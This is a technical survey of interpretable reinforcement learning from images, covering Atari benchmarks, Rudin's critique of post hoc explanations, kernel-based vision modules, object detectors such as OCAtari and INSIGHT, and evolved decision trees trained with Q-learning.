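# Interpretable reinforcement learning from images: evolved vision-and-decision pipelines and what transparency costs

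## Vision-based policies and what it means to inspect them

Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of them. Often the agent's only input is an image, such as the view from a robot's camera or the screen of a video game. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented the first deep neural network to learn control directly from such raw input, and games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s, have been a standard test since. Networks now play these games very well, but it is much harder to work out why a network presses a particular button at a particular moment. Some researchers have responded by building agents designed so that a person can read how they work.

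### A game of Pong

Pong, a video version of table tennis, is about the simplest of the Atari games. The agent moves the right-hand paddle, the computer moves the left-hand one, and a side scores when the ball gets past the other. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) applies the basic terms of reinforcement learning to Atari games, and they are easy to apply to Pong.

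A *state* is the complete situation of the game at one instant, everything that fixes what happens next once the player has moved the joystick. The console keeps nearly all of it in 128 bytes of memory. An *action* is one of the joystick-and-button combinations that the game accepts. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, part of the documentation for the emulator that most researchers use, lists six, though all that any of them can do to the paddle is move it up, move it down or leave it alone. The *reward* is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 on every other step. An *episode* is one whole game, which ends when either side reaches 21 points. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so in Pong it runs from −21 to 21. (Learning algorithms usually work with a discounted sum, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes early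 points count for more. Published scores are undiscounted.)

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. It is written as a function π(s, a) that gives the probability of taking action a in state s. An agent that plays from the screen receives a colour picture instead of s. The picture is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with three numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, or 100,800 numbers in all. A single picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

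### 1.7 million weights

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as canonical a set-up in which software converts each frame to grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent frames so that the input contains information about motion. The neural network then applies three convolutional layers, each of which slides small grids of numbers, called weights, across its input and multiplies and adds at every position. A further layer of 512 units combines the results, and a last layer turns those 512 values into one number per action. The agent takes the action with the highest number.

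This design, called the Deep Q-Network (DQN), is tiny by today's standards, but it still has 1,693,362 adjustable parameters in a game with 18 actions, according to *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2015). For Pong's six actions, the layer sizes in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) give 1,687,206 parameters, about 95 percent of them in one layer of 512 units. Choosing one action takes more than nine million multiplications.

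Anyone with the file can print every weight, but no single weight represents the ball, the paddle, or the idea that the ball is too low to reach. Whatever represents them is spread over thousands of weights that are also used for other things. A person who followed the arithmetic for one frame would get the right action without learning why it was right.

Pong gives one reason to think that what an agent relies on matters even when it wins. The computer's paddle moves by a fixed rule that depends on where the ball is, so its position reveals the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) recounts that agents with excellent scores relied on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. Their performance drops when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. This reliance could not be seen in the scores, but in a policy short enough to read, a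 reader would have found the opponent's position in one of the conditions.

### Explaining afterwards, or reading the thing itself

There are two ways to inspect a policy. A *post hoc explanation* uses a separate method to explain the network's output without changing the network. An *inherently interpretable* model doesn't need a separate explanation because a person can read the model's computation directly.

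The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for the second in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She starts by arguing that if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be the original model, and one could throw the network away and keep the explanation. An explanation simpler than its model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90 percent of cases, it is wrong on the other 10 percent, and the user does not know which those are.

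An explainer can also match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Since race correlates with both, an explainer could reproduce the predictions quite accurately with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model uses race.

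The most common post hoc tool for images is the saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most affect the output. Rudin objects that it shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how the network uses them. She prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Saliency maps can mislead about an agent whose behaviour we can watch, as well as about a still photograph. For *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three came with any more direct experimental evidence. They then tested a famous claim about Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Agents seem to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it, and saliency maps light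 up around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the experimenters mirror the wall. It did not, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. They concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but poor at confirming them.

Post hoc methods have become more rigorous since then. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the search for meaningful features inside a trained network, commonly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a small number of active features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies this to robots that act from camera images. Its method holds a feature at a set value while the robot runs to verify that the policy acts through that feature, a kind of check that the Breakout claim lacked. This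 answers much of the complaint about untested stories, but it doesn't answer Rudin's first argument, because a list of features is still a partial account of a much larger computation.

Her own argument is weaker for images, though. She usually calls a model interpretable if someone has constrained its form so that people can use it, for instance by keeping it short, and she thinks such models often give up no accuracy. Her strongest examples use tables whose columns already mean something, like age or number of past crimes. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where a single pixel has no such meaning.

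### A tree of pixels

The readable model in most of this work is the *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the action to take. In the strict definition of *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), each test compares a single input with a cutoff value, while looser versions let a test compare two inputs with each other. A usable tree for Pong might have just one test, which moves the paddle up if the ball is higher than the paddle and down otherwise.

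That test works only if someone has already found the ball. Suppose instead that the inputs are pixels on a toy screen, where the ball fills one cell of a ten-by-ten field and the paddle fills one cell of a separate ten-cell column at the edge. Each test can only check whether a given cell is lit. Finding the paddle takes a chain of nine tests. The tree then checks, one at a time, either the cells above the paddle or the rest of the field, whichever has fewer cells. This takes no tests when the paddle is at the top, since no ball can be higher, and 50 when it is near the middle. Over all ten paddle positions, the tree needs 259 tests to express a one-line rule. The number grows roughly with the cube of the screen's width, and at 84 by 84 the same construction needs 148,259 tests.

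Nobody could read such a tree. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) notes that a tree with an intractable number of nodes may be no more interpretable than a network with an intractable number of neurons. The tree would also play Pong badly, because what it learns about a ball in one cell doesn't apply to a ball in the next. Training would have to cover practically every arrangement, and shifting the picture by a single pixel would send the tree down the wrong branches. Convolutional networks avoid this problem because they apply the same small filter everywhere. Cutting the tree down to a readable size doesn't help, because a tree with four levels has at most 15 tests for a screen of 33,600 pixels.

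A tree is easier to understand when its input is shorter than the raw pixels, but the inputs also need meaningful names. In the human study of *ReShap* (2026), participants answered questions about a tree from inputs such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615" and "Feature 12 = 15111.683". A careful person can trace a path through that tree and get the answer right without understanding what is happening in the game.

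So the natural move is to split the job in two. One part takes the picture and returns a few named quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. The other part uses them to decide, and it can be a small tree. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) supports this split by pointing to human vision, since people quickly pick out a few spots that matter to a task and reason about those. Leonardo Custode and Giovanni Iacca built their interpretable pipelines on this division, and Custode (2023), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Decision Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, gives much the same reason as the toy example, that a single pixel may not carry enough meaning to base a decision on. The drawback is that a list of objects leaves out everything else in the picture. This is harmless in Pong but less so in a game with a maze, where, as *OCAtari* (2023)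 warns, agents may have trouble encoding the walls.

Hard yes-or-no tests also make the usual training method difficult to apply. Neural networks learn by gradients, which show how a tiny change in each weight would change the result, and the algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. But a tiny change to a cutoff usually changes no action, and a tree's shape can't change by tiny amounts. Evolutionary search doesn't need gradients. It starts with a *population* of candidate policies, many of them random and nearly all bad, and lets each play a few episodes. A candidate's average return is its *fitness*. *Selection* keeps the fitter candidates as parents, and *mutation* makes altered copies of them, for example with a different cutoff or a new test in place of an old leaf. The copies are then scored the same way, and the cycle repeats for perhaps a hundred generations. The method is flexible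 because it needs only a score, but for the same reason it favors any policy that scores highly, however the policy does so.

### Games that never vary

An agent learning to play Atari games could at first memorize a winning sequence of button presses and ignore the screen. The original console had no source of random numbers, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator-based platform used for nearly all this research, was initially just as predictable. Each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always led to the same result.

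Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they call the Brute, which records every sequence it has tried, follows the best so far and occasionally tries a variation. It is crude and fails in some games, such as Freeway, where it scored 1.1 against DQN's 32.2. But it averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders against DQN's 673, and 6,909 in Asterix against DQN's 3,501. Adding a little randomness to the controls cut the Brute's scores to 148 and 308, while DQN's changed little, at 687 and 3,123.

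The Brute memorises by design, so a similar result for ordinary networks is more troubling. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on seven Atari games that had no randomness. They converted each network into a finite-state machine, a chart of internal states and the moves between them. In all seven games, they could delete all but one option at every point where the next step depended on the screen, with no loss of score. This left a fixed list of actions for each game that did not depend on the screen. These lists scored 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing, both perfect scores, and 60 in Bowling.

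Their Pong machine won its points with a repeated "kill shot". Before pruning, one version chose once per point among three loops of moves, and an attention map for that choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The choice depended on a minute difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, although the map makes the machine appear to be following the ball. The networks did use the screen, but not for anything that affected the outcome. In a game without randomness, a perfect score can therefore come from real skill at tracking the ball or from a well-timed routine, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

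Researchers have several ways of adding chance. Starting each game after a random number of idle frames blocks the simplest memorisation, but everything after the start remains predictable, and Brute-like methods still do well. *Sticky actions*, which Machado and colleagues recommend, work throughout the game. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the emulator executes

A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, and the previous action a_{t−1} with probability ς.

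The standard value of ς is 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this was the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any lag in the controls.

*Frame-skipping* was introduced because the console draws 60 frames a second and few games call for that many decisions. The software repeats each chosen action for several frames, typically four, which makes learning faster and easier. This adds randomness only if the number of repeats varies at random, and the agent then cannot react to anything that happens while an action is still running.

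Papers often refer to these conditions only by the name of the environment in Gym, a widely used software library, and the names are a trap. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page decodes them:

| Name | Frames per chosen action | Chance of repeating the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| PongNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 |
| Pong-v4 | 2, 3 or 4, at random | 0 |
| PongDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0 |
| Pong-v0 | 2, 3 or 4, at random | 25% |
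| ALE/Pong-v5 | 4 | 25% |

The software specifies the random frame skip as (2, 5) and excludes the upper limit, so the skip is 2, 3 or 4 frames. "Pong-v4" uses this random skip without sticky actions, while "PongNoFrameskip-v4" has no randomness. A policy that always chooses the same action for the same image should play an identical game every time in "PongNoFrameskip-v4", so a hundred test episodes would provide no more information than one. Recent releases of the software register only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 versions by default.

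"With frame-skipping" can therefore mean different things. The original DQN results used a fixed skip of four frames, as did *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), and no sticky actions, according to the settings listed in *Dopamine* (2018). Custode and Iacca ran their pipelines on Pong-v4, which skips a random number of frames, and on its NoFrameskip counterpart. Custode considers the random skip harder because the time between images varies, which makes the ball's speed difficult to estimate, and because the agent cannot know how long its chosen action will last. He equates this with "sticky actions", but in the v4 environments the probability of repeating the previous action is zero, and all the uncertainty comes from the length of the skip.

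## Turning an image into a few named coordinates

Custode and Iacca's 2022 vision module takes a single colour frame and returns four numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of two objects. These numbers are the decision tree's only input. A reader who is wrong about what they mean will misunderstand the policy, even though the tree itself is readable.

### Two kernels and a maximum

To prepare the frame, software first cuts off the top 35 rows of pixels, which show the score and other status information, so that no policy can evolve to act on that information. It then shrinks the remaining 175 by 160 pixels to 96 by 96 and rescales the colour values to run from 0 to 1.

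Next comes convolution, the same operation as in the first layers of a Deep Q-Network. Each grid of weights, called a *kernel*, is 5 by 5 with one layer each for red, green and blue, and the sum of its 75 products at a given position is its response R there. The kernel fits in 92 by 92 positions, because its centre can't lie in the outermost two rows or columns, and the module computes a response for every one of them. It keeps only the location of the largest:

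(x*, y*) = argmax R(x, y)

"Argmax" means the position of the maximum, rather than its value. A second kernel, with its own weights, supplies the other pair of coordinates.

A toy version with a single grey layer shows the whole process. The screen below has a one-pixel ball and a paddle three pixels tall. The 3-by-3 kernel has a positive weight in the middle and negative weights around it.

```
Screen            Ball kernel     Responses

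0  0  0  0  0
0  1  0  1  0     -1 -1 -1         2 -3  1
0  0  0  1  0     -1  2 -1        -1 -4  0
0  0  0  1  0     -1 -1 -1         0 -2  1
0  0  0  0  0
```

The kernel gives 2 when centred on the ball, because every pixel around the ball is dark. It gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 when centred on the middle of the paddle, because it subtracts 1 for each of the lit pixels above and below. The largest response is in the top left corner of the response grid, which is column 1, row 1 of the screen, counting from 0. A second kernel, with 1s down its middle column and 0s elsewhere, gives its largest response, 3, at the middle of the paddle in column 3, row 2.

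The output is (1, 1) for the ball and (3, 2) for the paddle. Rows are numbered from the top, so the ball is higher, and a tree that compares the two vertical positions moves the paddle up. The peak follows the ball when it moves.

Each real kernel has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, so the module's two kernels have 150, compared with roughly 1.7 million parameters in a Deep Q-Network for Pong. The effective number is slightly lower, because multiplying a kernel by a positive number doesn't move the peak. The reduction in arithmetic is much smaller. Applying two kernels at 8,464 positions each takes about 1.27 million multiplications per frame, compared with about nine million for the network. The module is still easier for a person to understand, because all of its multiplications follow one short rule.

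People learn little about what a kernel does from reading its 75 weights. In practice, they mark its output on the frame and watch whether the mark stays on the ball. This only shows how the kernel behaves on the frames they watch, so they can miss frames where the mark jumps elsewhere.

### Ten patches and a memory

Custode and Iacca simplified the agent that Yujin Tang, Duong Nguyen and David Ha presented in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*. That agent also reduces an image to a few positions, but it finds them by comparing parts of the image with each other.

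It cuts a 96-by-96 colour image into overlapping squares of 7 by 7 pixels, moving four pixels at a time. This makes 23 × 23 = 529 patches, each a list of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. Stacked up, the lists form a matrix X with 529 rows. Two small weight matrices, W_k and W_q, compress every patch to four numbers in two different ways, known as its key and its query. The attention matrix then compares every key with every query:

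A = softmax((XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147)

The product has an entry for each pair of patches, and dividing by √147 keeps the entries from growing too large. Softmax turns each row into positive fractions that add up to 1.

Tang and colleagues treat the result as a vote. Row i shows how patch i divides a single vote among all 529 patches, including itself, and the sum of column j is the total that patch j receives. The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes, discards their contents and passes on only the positions of their centres, as twenty numbers. An LSTM, a small network that carries memory from one step to the next, turns these numbers into an action. Selecting the top ten patches has no useful gradient, which is one reason for evolving the agent.

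The attention matrix has 279,841 entries, but only 1,184 weights generate it. The controller, with 16 LSTM units, adds 2,483 parameters, bringing the total to 3,667. With these, the agent averaged 914 over 100 episodes of CarRacing, in which a car seen from above has to follow a randomly generated track, and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, in which the player dodges fireballs and earns a point for every step survived. The tasks are usually considered solved at 900 and 750. A larger model with 4.7 million parameters, which first learns to reconstruct the frames, scored 906 and 1,092.

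The table gives agents' average scores in CarRacing when the scenery was changed after training and they were not retrained.

| Agent | Original | Changed colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches and an LSTM | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model (reconstructs frames) | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| World-model architecture, evolved end to end | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
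| PPO (a standard deep learning method) | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

In DoomTakeCover, the agent scored 934 with higher walls, 1,120 with a new floor texture and 1,035 with a text box on the screen. The world model, which scored 959 on the original game in the same tests, scored below 250 each time. A controller that receives only ten positions can't react to a change in the scenery unless the change receives some of the votes.

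The authors admit that they chose alterations to suit their method and left the important objects unchanged. The agent failed under other changes. When they drew a false lane beside the real one, the car crossed over and drove in the false lane. When they replaced the grass with online videos, the agent selected patches on a cat with a white belly. With random noise as the background, the agent trained without noise scored −58. Agents trained from scratch in the noise did better, averaging 577 with ten patches and 660 with twenty, but their patches were always on the noise and never on the road. Presumably they located the road by the absence of patches.

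The ten patches are better evidence than a saliency map because they determine everything the controller receives, but they show only where that information comes from. More than two thirds of the parameters are in the LSTM, and nobody can tell from its weights how it chooses actions. It combines twenty coordinates with 16 units of memory, so the same picture can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

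A small tree could not simply replace the LSTM, because the patches are ordered by votes. The left kerb might be first in one frame and fourth in the next, so a test such as "is the first x below 40?" would refer to different objects in different frames. Custode and Iacca therefore gave each object its own kernel, so a tree can rely on the first pair of numbers always coming from the first kernel. However, a kernel can still land on the wrong object. In their best Boxing pipeline, the kernel that normally tracks the player sometimes lands on the opponent.

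### Reading the console's memory

Atari games allow a shortcut, since the emulator has to keep track of the objects to draw them. *OCAtari*, a software package from the Technical University of Darmstadt, lists each object's category, position, size and colour. It can find the objects by searching the picture for known colours in known regions. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the score have the same colour, but the paddle can only appear in a certain rectangle. OCAtari can also get the objects by decoding the console's 128 bytes of memory.

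To decode the memory, the developers let people and trained agents play while the colour method tracked the objects, then looked for bytes that rose and fell with each object's position. They also changed bytes by hand to see what moved on the screen. Some values need further processing, as in Kangaroo, where the memory stores the player's height as a category. The decoding is useful because reading memory is on average about 50 times faster than searching the picture.

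The memory method agrees well with the colour method, with an average F1 score of 93.9 on the seven games that the developers used to compare it with learned detectors. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported objects that are present) and recall (the share of present objects that are reported). A detection counts if it lies within five pixels. However, the same developers made both methods, and outsiders have found errors. For *PoE-World* (2025), researchers had to repair the package for Pong and Montezuma's Revenge because it missed some objects and drew boxes that did not touch when the objects did.

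Many readable policies start from such lists. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, also gave their agents ready-made object descriptions and left open how to extract them. This is a sensible way to study decisions in isolation, but such a policy does not act on images, and a robot with a camera has no stored object descriptions to look up.

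### Detectors that learn

Learning to find objects without labels usually means learning to rebuild the picture. SPACE, a network from 2020, estimates for each cell of an image whether an object is present, where it is and what it looks like, and training rewards it for reconstructing the frame from those estimates. SPOC, a later version, adds hints from motion. The developers of *OCAtari* compared the F1 scores of both with their memory method:

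| Game | SPACE | SPOC | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Boxing | 24.5 | 70.5 | 90.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Space Invaders | 87.5 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |
| Average of seven games | 31.5 | 77.3 | 93.9 |

Much of the difficulty comes from small objects. A ball, for example, covers only a few pixels, so a network can omit it and still reconstruct the frame almost perfectly.

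*Slot attention*, the most common approach since, has the same weakness. As *FORLA* (2025) describes it, the network starts with a set number of vectors, called slots, often with random values. Over several rounds, the slots compete for the image's features and are updated from the ones they get, until ideally each slot represents one object or a piece of background. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) reports that its version tends to lose very small objects in the background and struggles to separate neighbours that look alike. The standard score may hide this because it counts pixels, so large objects dominate it. A detector could score well on Pong's paddles and walls while missing the ball. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) advises caution with the score, partly for this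 reason.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, instead used large existing vision models to label the training data. For their system, INSIGHT, they recorded about 10,000 frames per game. One model outlined the objects in every tenth frame, and another tracked them through the video. They then trained a small convolutional network on these labels to predict each object's presence, position and size from four stacked frames. The network takes 2 milliseconds per step, compared with 40 for slot attention and 50 for SPACE. After three million training steps in Pong, a neural policy using its coordinates scored 19.7. The score was 17.2 with slot attention and −20.6 with SPACE, which means losing almost every point.

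INSIGHT's coordinates were off by an average of 1.4 percent of the screen's width or height in Pong, 4.2 percent in Seaquest, 10.3 percent in Space Invaders and 16.3 percent in Freeway. On the original screen, that is two or three pixels in Pong and about 30 in Freeway.

General-purpose vision-language models can also list the objects in an image, and they name them. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) tested three of them on 100 deliberately difficult frames from each of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 4 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.715, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.189 and GPT-4o 0.124. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. Size mattered here too. Claude scored 0.28 on Pong at the console's own resolution and 0.58 on frames enlarged to 1280 by 720.

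Baghel and Chopra tested how much such errors affect play by adding random noise to correct coordinates. When the noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of the screen, Claude's average score over 300 frames of Pong fell from −0.6 to −2.2, and its average in Breakout fell from 5.0 to 4.3. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, compared neural policies trained on true objects with policies trained on objects from SPACE with motion hints. In Pong, the best policies scored 19.0 with true objects and 16.8 with SPACE objects. In Boxing, they scored 97.0 and 65.0. Each score is an average of five games, so the Pong gap may not mean much, but the Boxing gap is too large to dismiss.

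### How a coordinate misleads

Argmax returns a position whether or not the object is present. If the ball disappears from the toy screen, as it does between points in Pong, the ball kernel's largest response drops from 2 to 1. This response occurs at both ends of the paddle, so the module outputs one end as the ball's position. The tree cannot detect the mistake because the module doesn't pass on the size of the response. A threshold would catch this case, but the tree would then need another input for whether the ball is present. The ten-patch agent has the same defect, since it selects ten patches even from pure noise.

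INSIGHT predicts whether each object exists and hides the coordinates of those that don't. Luo and colleagues added this because a policy could otherwise exploit the coordinates of missing objects. Grandien and colleagues set those coordinates to zero, which is riskier because zero is also a real position at the edge of the screen. A test for "the ball is above the paddle" could then come out true for a ball that is not there. *OCAtari*'s RAM-based method instead keeps blinking and hidden objects on its list, so a policy can react to a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man that no player could see in that frame.

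Objects that look alike cause a different kind of error. A second ball on the toy screen would get the same response of 2, and in a real image, tiny pixel differences would decide which ball the module reports. The coordinate could jump from one to the other and back without either ball moving much. The pipeline of Grandien and colleagues numbers objects of the same kind by their distance from the player, so two enemies swap numbers whenever the farther one becomes the nearer. Its classifier also confused categories, labelling many trees in Skiing as the player. Slots have no inherent order. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports more reliable tracking with Slot Contrast, which trains slots to stay with the same object from frame to frame. Memory reading largely avoids the problem because it can follow an object by where the game stores it.

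The tree gets no information about motion, because Custode and Iacca's module works on one frame at a time. An approaching ball and a departing ball at the same spot produce the same four numbers and therefore the same action. The LSTM solves this with its memory, INSIGHT uses four frames, and agents trained on *OCAtari* lists received positions from the last two frames.

A kernel module could do the same by keeping its previous output, which would add four inputs. But subtracting positions magnifies their errors. If a ball moves two pixels between frames and each position may be off by one pixel, the measured movement can be anything from zero to four. A jump to a look-alike would look like a sudden burst of speed. Luo and colleagues found such a mistake in one of INSIGHT's automatically written explanations, which misdescribed the movement of the agent's paddle, and they suspected that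 fluctuating coordinates were the cause.

The designer also has to decide how many objects to look for. Two kernels suffice for a ball and a paddle, but Space Invaders can have 50 objects on the screen, and a kernel for each would give a tree 100 inputs. With slots, choosing too many splits one object into pieces, while choosing too few leaves some objects without their own slot. Some recent methods adjust the number as they go, but *RICOLA* (2026) warns that simply penalising extra slots can conflict with reconstruction and produce useless groupings. INSIGHT allows for 256 objects in each of four frames, which makes 2,048 coordinates. That is too many for a person to take in, although training pushes the policy to use few of them.

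In *Playing Atari with few neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2021) let the number of features grow instead. Their vision module adds new image parts to a dictionary as it encounters them, and describes each frame with a binary code that marks which parts are present. With this code as input, networks of 6 to 18 neurons could play several Atari games. The code can show that a part is absent, which argmax can't, but it contains no coordinates for a decision tree to compare.

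A longer list of objects still leaves out anything that is not an object. *Frog Soup* (2025) points out that the *OCAtari* list for Frogger omits the boundary between road and river and the five home bases that the frog has to reach. A policy given perfect coordinates for every car and log would still have no coordinates for the frog's destination.

Finally, the coordinates need names. Evolution selects kernels by the game score alone, and a person adds the label "ball" after looking at the frames. In DoomTakeCover, the ten-patch agent often selected the player's face at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that it served as a fixed point for judging the distance to the fireballs, but they did not test this. Luo and colleagues call the matching of variables to objects "concept grounding" and use GPT-4 for it, supplying descriptive names and a summary of the game. In *Object-Centric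 World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a few frames are labelled by hand before training, so the names are at least part of the design.

A coordinate's name can also become wrong during training. INSIGHT keeps adjusting its vision network while the policy learns from rewards. For the objects the policy used, this cut the coordinate error from 3.1 to 1.3 percent in Pong, but in Breakout the error rose from 2.5 to 5.4 percent. The final Breakout policy still scored 409.6, against a human reference of 31.8. In Freeway, the coordinates the policy used were off by an average of 14.8 percent, and it still scored 32.7 against a human 29.6. Training on rewards favours numbers that lead to good actions, whether or not they are true positions. INSIGHT has a separate training term that pulls its coordinates back towards the objects, but Custode and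 Iacca's kernels have no such term, so only a check against the frames can show whether the coordinates labelled "the ball" still follow the ball.

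## Evolving the decision tree together with the vision module

Custode and Iacca evolve the kernels and the tree at the same time because each depends on the other. A tree that compares two heights plays well only if the kernels find the right two objects, and good kernels earn no score until a tree uses their coordinates. The method grew out of earlier work on tasks whose inputs are already named variables.

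### Tests by evolution, actions by learning

Designing a decision tree requires choosing how to divide the possible inputs into regions and which action to take in each region. Custode and Iacca (2020), in *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find the tests that divide the inputs, and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to learn the action for each leaf while the tree is used in the environment.

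The evolutionary half is *grammatical evolution*. Each candidate is a list of whole numbers, and a grammar lists the pieces that may fill each gap in a program. To fill a gap, the software takes the next number in the list, divides it by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one, counting from 0. The table shows this for CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The numbers on the left are invented, but the grammar and the resulting tree come from Custode's thesis. The table omits gaps with only one option.

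| Number | Gap to fill | Options | Remainder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | input for the first test | 4 | 3 | angular velocity of the pole |
| 12 | comparison | 2 | 0 | less than |
| 91 | cutoff | 168 | 91 | 0.074 |
| 5 | what follows if true | 2 | 1 | another test |
| 2 | input for the second test | 4 | 2 | angle of the pole |
| 30 | comparison | 2 | 0 | less than |
| 128 | cutoff | 84 | 44 | 0.022 |
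| 8, 4, 16 | the three remaining branches | 2 | 0 | leaves |

The tree now has two tests and three leaves, but the leaves have no actions yet. Each leaf starts with one random number per possible action, an estimate of the discounted return from taking that action there. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and, in CartPole, tries a random one on 5 percent of steps. Suppose that action a in leaf s brings a reward r and leads to a situation that belongs to leaf s′. Q-learning then updates the estimate:

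Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new leaf, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, an old estimate of 2, a reward of 1 and a best next estimate of 3, the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.17. Ordinary Q-learning keeps separate estimates for every state, but here all situations that end in the same leaf share them, so learning is fast if the tests group situations sensibly and fails otherwise.

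The tree's fitness is its average return over these learning episodes. Its offspring inherit the tests but learn their own estimates. In CartPole, the tree above scored the maximum of 500 after its leaves learned to push left when both tests are true and right otherwise.

Custode also tried the method on two harder tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses a point on every step. In LunarLander, a rocket has to land gently. Some trees tested one input at a time, and others tested a weighted sum of all inputs, which is more flexible but harder to read. For comparison, Custode also ran evolution alone, using grammatical evolution to choose the actions too. The scores below are averages over the best trees from ten runs, on new episodes.

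| Task (score that counts as solved) | Inputs per test | With Q-learning | Runs that solved it | Evolution alone | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (475) | one | 497.3 | 10 | 470.9 | 5 |
| CartPole | all | 495.7 | 9 | 497.7 | 10 |
| MountainCar (−110) | one | −108.2 | 7 | −112.7 | 5 |
| MountainCar | all | −110.3 | 5 | −108.4 | 8 |
| LunarLander (200) | all | 213.1 | 10 | 147.2 | 6 |

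According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the two-level scheme gives a boost in "non-trivial environments", but the evidence for this comes mostly from LunarLander. Q-learning also helped the one-input trees in CartPole, but neither difference in MountainCar was statistically significant, and one of them favoured evolution alone. The LunarLander average of 213 is doubtful, because Custode gives it as 246 in another table, with nearly the same spread. The higher number is more plausible, since the best tree's score of 272 is too far above 213 for ten runs with that spread.

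No tree with one input per test learned to land the rocket satisfactorily, so short, simple tests are not always enough. Custode also added noise to the inputs, which matters because kernels produce noisy coordinates. The best one-input tree for CartPole tolerated noise with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The best one for MountainCar performed worse with noise even below 0.005, the smallest step between cutoffs in its grammar.

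### Rule lists and archives

Other papers reuse the combination of evolved tests and learned leaves. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (Genetti, 2025) applies it to supply chains. *Quality Diversity Evolutionary Learning of Decision Trees* (Ferigo, Custode and Iacca, 2023) replaces the search for a single best tree with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that fills a grid with the best tree found for each combination of complexity and behaviour.

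*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) kept such a grid but dropped both the tree and the Q-learning. Its policy is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule whose conditions all hold determines the action. Fitness is the average return over five episodes minus a penalty for each condition. In CartPole, evolution took five generations and under four seconds to find a single rule, which pushes right if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. This rule is nearly a mirror image of Custode's tree, and it also scored 500.

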